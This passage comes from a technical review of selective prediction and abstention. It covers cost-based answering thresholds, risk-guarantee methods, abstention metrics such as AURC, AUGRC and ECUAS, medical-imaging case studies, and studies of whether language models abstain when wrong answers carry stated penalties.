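Suppose that, after the film, pneumonia and COVID-19 each have a 50% probability, and that a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses λ = 9 points. Answering now would lose 4 points on average, so the model should abstain without more information. A swab that identifies the right illness 95% of the time would raise the probability above the 90% threshold, and answering would then earn 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points on average. The model should request the swab if doing so deducts less than half a point. If the swab were right only 85% of the time, the model would abstain whatever the result, so the swab would not improve its average score.

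Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient will be back in hospital within a year, and the probability is still 50% after every available test. More tests would only add cost and delay. The most useful response is probably to report the 50%, which the doctor can use to plan the patient's care.

A third patient has a rare disease that was missing from the training data. More tests may not help the model, because it has never learned what the disease looks like. A specialist might recognize it at once, so it makes sense to defer to one.

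The model might output the same 50% in all three cases, and the usual estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not distinguish them either. It is more practical to ask what someone could still find out before the decision is due.

### Guaranteeing the error rate among answered cases

Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for abstaining, which a hospital may be unable to specify. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) describes an alternative that answers as many cases as possible while keeping the selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, within a set limit.

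Trying many confidence thresholds on labeled cases and keeping the lowest one with an error rate under the limit tends to underestimate the error rate, because with enough thresholds, one will probably meet the limit by luck. Three methods correct for this bias. Like conformal prediction, they work with any model but need calibration cases from the same population as the future ones.

In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv published selective classification with guaranteed risk, an algorithm that searches for a threshold by repeated halving. At each threshold, it computes the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the errors observed, and it makes this limit more conservative to allow for the number of attempts. The true selective risk is below the final limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they guaranteed an error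 rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the model's top five.

Learn then Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit at each threshold. One version starts at a strict threshold, moves down in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first hypothesis it can't reject. Because the order is fixed, each test can use the full 5% significance level. The method can also control other averages, such as the rate of missed cancers, or several at once.

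Conformal risk control (2022) gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data. It requires a loss that never increases as the threshold for answering rises. The error rate among answered cases doesn't qualify, because a higher threshold can remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The method can instead limit the share of all cases that the model answers wrongly. With 999 calibration cases and a 2% limit on that share, it picks the lowest threshold at which the model answers at most 19 cases wrongly, since (19 + 1) / 1,000 = 2%.

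| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Selective classification with guaranteed risk | Error rate among answered cases | With a chosen probability over calibration samples |
| Learn then Test | Any chosen average, including the error rate among answered cases | With a chosen probability over calibration samples |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss over all cases, answered or not | On average over calibration samples |

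A model's error rate can be much lower over all cases than over the cases it answers. A model that answers 40 of 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong meets a 2% error limit over all cases, although half of its answers are wrong.

### How many cases a guarantee needs

If a model answers 300 cases without an error, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A single error raises that limit to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% takes 473 answered cases in total, with no further errors. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answered cases without an error.

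Abstention increases the number of labeled cases needed to verify a model's error rate, because only answered cases count. A model that answers 30% of cases needs 1,000 labeled cases to produce 300 answers. Searching for the threshold on the same data increases the number further. With 1,000 calibration cases, Geifman and El-Yaniv's search tests about ten thresholds and allows a 0.5% chance that the error bound for each is wrong, instead of 5%, so verifying an error rate of at most 1% requires about 530 answered cases without an error.

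The limit also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If 10 of the 300 patients had COVID-19 and the model got all 10 right, its error rate on the COVID-19 cases it answers could still be as high as 26%.

### Abstention on brain scans

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) tested abstention on 1,000 brain scans. Alshamlan fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, a model that processes medical images and text, for this task. The model abstained if its confidence was below 60% or the entropy of its probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) was above 1.

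Without abstention, the model made 34 errors on 1,000 scans, a rate of 3.40%. With abstention, it withheld 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, and made 22 errors on the other 982 scans, for a selective risk of 2.24% (95% interval about 1.5% to 3.4%). Withholding 18 answers at random would have left the expected error rate at 3.40%, and withholding only wrong answers would have lowered it to 1.63%.

Abstaining avoided 12 errors and gave up 6 right answers, so it raises the total score if the penalty for an error is more than half a point. With a penalty of λ = 9, the total rises from 660 to 762 points. But the best confidence threshold for this penalty is 90%, far above the 60% used, so a stricter threshold might have done better. Alshamlan couldn't check this because the study hadn't kept the individual probabilities.

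The study has no record of which data were used to choose the thresholds, and Alshamlan calls the result exploratory. The scans have no patient identifiers, so several may be of the same person. In that case, the 1,000 scans provide less evidence than 1,000 independent cases would.

### What a lower error rate can hide

Abstention can lower the error rate by excluding the patients who most need a diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 patients are screened for a condition that 100 of them have. A calibrated model gives 900 patients a 5% probability and the other 100 a 55% probability. If it answers every case, it finds 55 of the sick patients and makes 90 errors, a rate of 9%. If it abstains on the 100 least certain cases, the error rate falls to 5%, but it classifies all 900 remaining patients as healthy, including 45 who are sick.

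*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a test of abstention on gastrointestinal images with a shift in resolution. When the model answered only the quarter of cases it was surest about, its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. The gain came mostly from recognizing normal images better, and the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images it answered.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* that abstention could make performance worse. They trained models to detect 25 conditions from the chest X-rays and health records of intensive-care patients. One model, MedFuse, had an average AUC of 0.739 when it answered every case, but 0.705 averaged over different abstention rates. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the second figure to 0.764, though the gains varied by condition and were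 rarely statistically significant.

They blame poor calibration on the rarer outcome, citing a calibration error of 49 percentage points among patients who had the condition, compared with 2 points overall. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a calibrated model can show a large gap when patients are grouped by their true condition. The model in the screening example is perfectly calibrated, yet the sick patients have an average predicted probability of only 32.5%, and abstaining on the uncertain cases lowers the AUC from 0.75 to 0.5. Better calibration alone may therefore not fix the problem. A hospital also needs to check how many sick patients still get an answer from the model and what happens to those who don't.

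### Abstaining can also do harm

Whether abstention is safe depends on what happens next. Suppose nobody can read the film until the next day, and waiting scores 8 points for a healthy patient but only 1 for a sick one. For the example patient, abstaining then averages 7.3 points, less than the 9.01 for going home, so a risk-neutral agent should not abstain. Its CVaR at the 5% level is 1, less than the 4 for testing, so a risk-averse agent should not abstain either.

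The penalty for abstaining, c, can also differ between patients assessed with the same model. An hour's delay matters much more for a suspected stroke than for a routine check. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which c varies by case. A single confidence threshold is therefore right only if delay harms every patient equally.

An abstention can affect the person who receives the case, even without a delay. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). In three of those six cases, the scores were mostly wrong. One group of clinicians saw these scores, and the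 other group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw its scores and 64% when it abstained. Abstention prevented most of the loss of accuracy from bad advice. But when clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than without AI. They also gave fewer unnecessary treatments, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. If a missed pneumonia is much worse than an unneeded course of antibiotics, the patients may have been worse off than with no AI.

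Jabbour and colleagues didn't establish why this happened. Clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia score next to a high heart failure score as a sign that pneumonia was unlikely. The test conditions also favored abstention, because the team chose by hand which scores to hide, and those scores were right only 10% of the time. In practice, a model has to detect its own errors, and the model used on the brain scans detected 12 of 34.

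## Metrics for models that can abstain

The brain-scan model had an acceptance rate (the share of cases it answered) of 98.2% and a selective risk (the average loss on those cases, counting each error as 1) of 2.24%. (Papers on abstention call the acceptance rate "coverage", which has nothing to do with the coverage of a prediction set.)

Selective risk means little without the acceptance rate, because most models can lower their selective risk by answering fewer cases. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that selective risk is undefined for a model that never answers.

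The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against the acceptance rate for every confidence threshold. If the model's confidence is informative, selective risk falls as the model answers fewer cases. If the confidence scores are random, the curve stays flat at the overall error rate.

### One threshold or all of them

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish two reasons for evaluating such a model. A hospital that has already chosen a threshold wants to know how the model performs at that threshold. Selective risk suits this purpose because it measures how likely a patient's prediction is to be wrong, given that the model made one. A researcher comparing ways of computing confidence doesn't know which threshold anyone will choose, and needs a single number that summarizes performance across all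 thresholds.

A good score for the whole curve doesn't guarantee a good result at the hospital's threshold. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives the example of a policy that beats its rival when it answers 50–70% of cases but loses at 80%. This policy can still have the better area under the curve, although a hospital that needs to answer 80% of cases should choose the rival.

### AURC and one confident error

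The most common single-number summary of the risk-coverage curve is the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all acceptance rates, so lower is better. To compute it, a tester sorts the predictions from most to least confident, finds the error rate for the first prediction, the first two, and so on, and averages these rates.

Suppose a model makes ten predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong prediction is the most confident one, the error rate among the k most confident predictions is 1/k, and the AURC is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 0.293. If it swaps ranks with the second most confident prediction, the first term becomes 0 and the AURC falls by about a third, to 0.193.

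| Position of the error | AURC | Average share of undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| Ninth | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| Least confident | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The last column uses what Traub and colleagues call generalized risk, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all cases, including those on which the model abstained. An error is "undetected" if the model answers instead of abstaining. The most confident prediction is among the answers at all ten acceptance rates, so an error there adds 1/10 to the risk at every rate, while an error in the second most confident prediction adds 1/10 at nine of them.

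AURC can even rank a model with many more errors above one with fewer. If a model gets its six least confident predictions out of ten wrong, its AURC is 0.262, which is better than the 0.293 of a model that gets only its most confident prediction wrong. The average share of undetected errors is 0.21 for the first model and 0.10 for the second.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues propose using this average instead, under the name AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve). It depends on only two properties of the model:

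AUGRC = (1 − ranking quality) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

Ranking quality is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUGRC is the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the first is an error and has the higher confidence. The second term of the formula covers pairs in which both are errors, and no ranking can remove it. (The formula assumes a large test set. For the ten predictions above, it gives 0.095 and 0.085 instead of 0.10 and 0.09.)

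Take one model with an accuracy of 0.90 and a ranking quality of 0.80, and another with 0.80 and 0.95:

- First model: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10² = 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023
- Second model: 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.20 + ½ × 0.20² = 0.008 + 0.020 = 0.028

The first model is better by this measure. The second is much better at identifying its errors, but it makes twice as many. AURC also depends on where the errors fall in the ranking, so the same two numbers don't determine it.

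Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods of scoring confidence on six image datasets. On five of the six, the top three methods under AUGRC differed from those under AURC. The rankings were mostly stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance in the choice of test images doesn't explain the difference.

Some of these changes matter little in practice. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, eight of the 13 scores had nearly the same AUGRC, between 0.00338 and 0.00344.

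On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking quality than another but a worse AURC, mainly because of four very confident errors out of 446. Both methods' most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring labeling mistakes.

### The case for AURC

A risk-averse user might want confident errors to count heavily. A hospital that plans to answer only the 40% of cases the model is surest about would do better with the model that makes six errors in ten cases, because all six fall among the cases it withholds. The model whose one error is on its most confident case would get one in four of its answers wrong.

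In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show how strongly AURC favors such a hospital. AURC weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. AUGRC weights each error by G, so the same two errors have weights of 0.5 and 0.99.

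Traub and colleagues object to the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) because it doesn't always improve when accuracy and ranking quality both improve, as they think a metric should. But their measure of ranking quality gives equal weight to every pair in which a wrong answer ranks above a right one, wherever the pair falls in the ranking. Someone who cares most about the top of the ranking would reject that equal weighting.

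Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, used excess AURC to test malware classifiers, whose confident errors may pass without review. Excess AURC is a classifier's AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking with the same number of errors. At every labeling budget they tried, the classifier with the best F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, was not the one with the best confidence ranking by this measure.

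One problem with using AURC to measure risk aversion is noise. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, remark that the order among highly confident predictions usually means little, and AURC gives these predictions the most weight. On a test set of 1,000 cases, the selective risk at an acceptance rate of 1% is computed from ten cases.

AURC also weights errors by the model's confidence, not by the harm they do. Mistaking one mild illness for another at 99% confidence counts for more than missing a cancer at 60%. A hospital that expects its model to answer few cases could average the risk over only the acceptance rates it is considering. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC of this kind.

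Testers can also report both metrics, which take the same sorted list to compute. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does so. Comparing AURC values between papers is harder, because the value depends on details of the computation:

- If many predictions have the same confidence, their order is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over random orders within each group of ties.
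- If a study trains several models on different parts of the data, it can average their AURC values or pool all the predictions first. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that the two results can differ appreciably, because each model's confidence is on its own scale.

### Why calibration error can't rank these models

Both areas use only the order of the confidence values and ignore the values themselves. Calibration error uses the values but ignores their order, and neither is enough on its own. Suppose half of a hospital's cases are easy, and a model gets 95% of those right and 70% of the rest. Three versions of the model give the same answers but state different confidence. Abstaining incurs a loss of 0.2, so the hospital accepts answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

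| Version | Stated confidence, easy / hard | Calibration error (ECE) | AURC | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 95% / 70% | 0 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| Overconfident | 99% / 85% | 0.095 | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| Same for every case | 82.5% / 82.5% | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The calibrated version answers the easy cases and abstains on the hard ones, while the other two answer everything. Yet it has the same ECE (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) as the third version and the same AURC as the second.

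Recalibration often leaves abstention unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that, at a given acceptance rate, a model's ranking of cases alone determines which ones it answers. For example, temperature scaling on a two-class problem changes the probabilities but not their order, so it can bring the ECE close to zero without better separating the model's errors from its correct predictions.

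ECE is also poorly suited to comparing models that give different answers, because it measures whether confidence matches correctness, and each model has its own set of correct answers. *ECUAS_n* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) likens this to testing the models on different datasets. One model can have a lower calibration error just because its errors were easier to predict. The usual bins can also hide errors that cancel out. If half the cases in a bin are overconfident by 10 points and half are underconfident by 10, the bin shows no error. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* restates the general result that binning understates the true calibration error.

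Calibration still matters for the hospital in the table, which sets its threshold from the penalty for abstaining and takes the stated confidence literally. It also matters when a condition is rare. Across the 25 conditions that Lechuga López and colleagues studied, abstention helped less, or did harm, where calibration error was higher among patients with the condition, although even a model that is calibrated across all patients can show this error.

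### Expected cost and ECUAS

If c is the cost of abstaining, the last column of the table is

average cost = selective risk × acceptance rate + c × (1 − acceptance rate)

For the calibrated version, this is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.125. The formula combines errors and abstentions in one number. It is a proper scoring rule if the user follows the threshold rule, so confidence that matches the true probability of being correct gives the lowest expected loss.

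However, a result for one value of c may not hold for others. The overconfident version has a higher cost than the calibrated one if c is between 0.15 and 0.30, where it answers the hard cases when it should abstain, or between 0.01 and 0.05, where it does the same with the easy ones. At any other value of c, the two have the same cost. Estienne and colleagues therefore average the cost over a range of values of c, and call the result ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems).

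For a single prediction with stated probability of error u, the calculation works as follows:

1. If c is less than u, the user rejects the answer and pays c.
2. If c is at least u, the user accepts the answer and pays 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. The metric averages these payments over c, with weights proportional to cⁿ⁻¹. The tester chooses n.

With n = 1, all values of c count equally. With n = 0, low values of c count more, and these are the ones at which a user accepts only very confident answers. As n grows, the metric approaches the plain error rate. When the number of possible answers is large, the penalties simplify to:

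| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | u | u + ln(1/u) |
| n = 1 | u² | 1 + (1 − u)² |

The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 4.6 with n = 0 and 1.98 with n = 1. At 60% confidence, the penalties are almost the same, 1.32 and 1.36. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. With n = 1, the metric equals the error rate plus the Brier score of the stated confidence, which is useful for checking published values.

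With n = 0, the three versions in the example have ECUAS scores of 0.43, 0.48 and 0.48. ECUAS therefore ranks the calibrated version first, which neither ECE nor AURC could do alone.

ECUAS and AURC also ranked two real classifiers in opposite orders on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs. VGG19 had a better AURC (0.082) than ResNet20, a much smaller network (0.112). ResNet20 had a better ECUAS with n = 0 (0.61, against 0.97 for VGG19, on a scale where always stating the base rates scores 1), because VGG19 was badly overconfident. Recalibration improved VGG19's ECUAS to 0.50, while its AURC became slightly worse.

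The right metric depends on how the user sets the threshold. A hospital that tunes the threshold on its own labeled cases doesn't need predictions made with 95% confidence to be correct 95% of the time, and it would do well with VGG19 as it stands. Estienne and colleagues accept that ECUAS may not suit such users. ECUAS suits a hospital that reads the confidence as a probability, or one whose costs vary from patient to patient.

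One AURC value in their tests can't be right under the usual definition. They report an error rate of 23.1% and an AURC of 0.673 for a small language model that stated its own confidence on trivia questions. At that error rate, the highest possible AURC is about 0.57, which occurs when every error has higher confidence than every right answer. Models that state their own confidence tend to give many answers the same value, and these ties may have distorted the calculation.

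### Choosing the range of costs

Averaging over all trade-offs includes some that nobody faces. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. The Brier score is twice the average loss from a forecaster's decisions when all trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms are equally likely. It therefore gives equal weight to doctors who would treat at a 1% risk and doctors who would wait for 99%.

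Published guidelines recommend tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, above a risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four prediction models, one of them trained for a threshold of 2%. That model had the worst Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. It was the best when they averaged the loss only over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

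The ECUAS formula allows the same restriction, because its weights can be zero outside a chosen range of c. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) leaves the choice open by plotting average utility against how much the user values a correct abstention, instead of against the acceptance rate. Few papers do anything similar. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found proper scoring rules in fewer than 15% of those on yes-or-no classifiers.

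### Unequal harm

The metrics so far have given every error a loss of 1. Suppose a model makes ten predictions and gets two wrong, its most confident and its least confident. One error is minor, with a loss of 1, and the other is severe, with a loss of 20. The AURC is 0.303 whichever error is more confident. If each error is weighted by its own loss, the AUGRC is 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.30 when the minor error is more confident, and 0.10 × 20 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.01 when the severe one is.

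*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) proves that any metric that uses only the order of right and wrong answers has this blind spot. It also shows that cost-weighted AURC, which weights errors by the points they lose, doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose answer A has a 10% chance of being right and loses 0.1 points if wrong, while answer B has a 90% chance of being right and loses 1 point if wrong. The expected loss from errors is 0.09 points for A and 0.10 for B, so under cost-weighted AURC, the model should give A first. But if a right answer earns 1 point, A is worth 0.01 points on average and B is worth 0.80. *UtilityBench* therefore averages utility over all cases, including the value of right answers and the penalty for abstaining.

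Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst cases, can replace the average loss over all cases at each threshold. In an example with 1,000 patients and a model with two possible thresholds, a severe error adds 100 points to the loss, a minor one 10 and an abstention 2.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 800 | 600 |
| Errors (severe ones) | 8 (2) | 4 (2) |
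| Selective risk, as an error rate | 1.0% | 0.67% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of answered cases | 32.5 | 36.7 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of all cases | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| Average cost per patient | 0.66 | 1.02 |

The stricter threshold removes only minor errors, because the model was confident about both severe ones. The error rate falls, but the CVaR of the answered cases rises because the same two severe errors now make up a larger share of them. The CVaR over all 1,000 patients falls. A report of CVaR therefore needs to state which cases the figure covers.

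The hospital can calculate all of these figures only if it knows how each case turned out. If some patients it sends home never return, the data are compatible with a range of CVaR values, and *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to calculate that range. Suppose the looser threshold's 792 apparently right answers include ten patients whose outcomes nobody recorded. If all ten were severe errors, the CVaR over all cases would be 100 instead of 26.4.

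### What to report at the chosen threshold

Once a hospital has picked a threshold, the area under a curve is of little use to it. It needs the following figures for that threshold:

- **Acceptance rate and selective risk, with intervals.** At the looser threshold, the 95% interval is about 77% to 82% for the acceptance rate and 0.5% to 2.0% for the error rate. The error rate at the stricter threshold has an interval of 0.3% to 1.7%, so the apparent improvement may be chance. To compare two models, testers should resample the cases and score both models on each resample, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* does, because both find the same cases hard.
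- **The severity of the remaining errors.** This means a count of each kind of error as well as the CVaR. Two severe errors among 800 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 0.9%. The count should include severe cases that the model withheld. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, about 70% of test cases belong to the lowest grade of disease, and a policy that withheld all the others would look accurate while diagnosing nobody who was ill.
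- **The total cost over a range of plausible costs.** The cost of abstaining is usually the least certain number. In the example, the looser threshold has the lower average cost if an abstention costs more than 0.2 points, and the stricter one if it costs less.

A hospital that may not exceed a fixed error rate can report the share of cases its model can answer within that limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports this share for several limits and checks on separate data that the error rate stays below each one.

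The hospital's attitude to risk can matter more than the exact penalty for abstaining. In the example, the CVaR over all patients is lower with the stricter threshold as long as the penalty is below 10 points. For any penalty between 0.2 and 10 points, a risk-neutral hospital should choose the looser threshold, and one that minimizes this CVaR should choose the stricter one.

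## Language models asked to weigh the cost of a wrong answer

A hospital can adjust the confidence threshold of an X-ray classifier when the penalty for an error changes. A language model usually decides for itself whether to answer, so the person asking has to state the penalty for a wrong answer, and the model has to act on it. Most of the models researchers tested on this in 2025 and 2026 abstained far too rarely when the penalty was high. One likely reason is that the usual benchmarks reward guessing.

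### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks for language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. An abstention scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how evaluating models for accuracy can favor the less reliable of two models. The team, most of whom have worked at OpenAI, tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

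| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5. GPT-5-mini was less accurate only because it abstained, and it was slightly more accurate than o4-mini when both models were told to guess.

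Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so it may reward guessing too.

Some errors arise before anyone grades the model, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a calibrated model's error rate on facts such as birthdays will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these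 questions, but developers who select models by accuracy have little reason to keep that behavior.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, a format they call an open rubric. A tester can then ask the same questions with different penalties for a wrong answer and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. If the penalty is λ, the model should answer only when its confidence is above λ / (1 + λ), as in Chow's rule.

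The rule can also offer credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by four gives 1, 0 and −3, so the decision is the same as with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. This version needs less arithmetic because the credit equals the confidence threshold for answering. A model with 70% confidence only has to compare 0.70 with 0.75 to decide to abstain.

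In February 2026 the team tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with credits equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the average score for all four models, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

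The same experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. With stated rules, it raised the score at every penalty above zero. The score also rose at a penalty of zero, but there the team used a different safeguard, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.

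Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A doctor who asks about a drug dose expects the model to infer that an error would be serious, and an open rubric doesn't test whether it can.

### Models that ignored the penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that language models barely responded to stated penalties for wrong answers. Its test, RiskEval, covered ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, all released by the end of 2025. The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted λ points for a wrong answer, with λ between 0.1 and 100. It also asked the model to state its confidence.

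The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts). Over this range of penalties, the threshold for answering rises from 9% to 99%, but abstention rates stayed nearly flat on all three benchmarks. A second prompt with instructions to abstain when confidence was too low made almost no difference.

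Stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. Wang and colleagues could therefore apply the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence and calculate what the model would have scored. They divided scores by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. On this scale, a model that answers everything at λ = 10 and gets 20% right scores (0.2 − 8) / 11 = −0.71, and one that always abstains scores 0.

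| Model, Humanity's Last Exam, penalties of 10 or more | Own decisions | Threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The threshold helped all ten models, but none reached zero. Their stated confidence was too high for the threshold to work properly. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, with a calibration error of 58 percentage points.

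These gains are also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they look, because even withholding answers at random raises the score when the average answer loses points. Withholding half of its answers at random would have halved GPT-5-mini's loss, to about −0.27. GPT-5-nano's score of −0.004 is almost exactly the zero it would have received for withholding every answer.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, also found that models changed their behavior little as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. They gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, questions from GSM8K, GPQA and a medical licensing exam, with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a 10% error rate, a model that answers every question scores below zero once the penalty exceeds 9.

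It isn't clear why the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more, because the studies differed in several ways and nobody has varied these one at a time. Kalai and colleagues tested developers' larger models on short factual questions, whereas RiskEval included several small or fast versions and used expert exams. RiskEval also never showed models the threshold, and its main prompt told them to provide their best answer. But wording may matter little, because Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small check that stated penalties instead of credits.

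### Too many answers and too many abstentions

An earlier study, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), found errors in both directions. It told models how many points they would gain or lose on multiple-choice questions, with abstention worth 0. The table gives the share of GPQA questions on which three models from 2024 abstained.

| Points if right / wrong | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best policy |
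|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 7% | 42% | 6% | Always abstain |
| 1 / −8 | 6% | 22% | 5% | Answer if at least 89% sure |
| 1 / −4 | 4% | 16% | 4% | Answer if at least 80% sure |
| 4 / −1 | 4% | 6% | 5% | Always answer |
| 8 / −1 | 3% | 6% | 3% | Always answer |
| 1 / 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% | Always answer |

With four choices, 8 points for a right answer and a 1-point penalty for a wrong one, even a random guess earns 8/4 − 3/4 = 1.25 points on average, so abstaining is always a mistake. In the first row, a model can only lose points by answering, yet GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro still answered more than 90% of the questions.

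This agrees with RiskEval better than the two summaries suggest. A model that abstains on about 5% of questions whatever the stakes abstains slightly too often when guessing is worthwhile and far too rarely when errors are heavily penalized. GPT-4o got only about half of these questions right, so with a penalty of 8 it should have abstained on far more than 6% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the exception, clearly responded to the stakes, but still answered most questions when no answer could raise its score.

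The models could do the arithmetic. In a second experiment, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* replaced the questions with four closed boxes, one of which held a prize. When opening a box lost points on average, the same three models declined to open one 93% to 100% of the time. The team read 100 sampled responses from each experiment. The models calculated an expected value in 95 of the responses to the box problems, but in only 4 of the responses to the exam questions.

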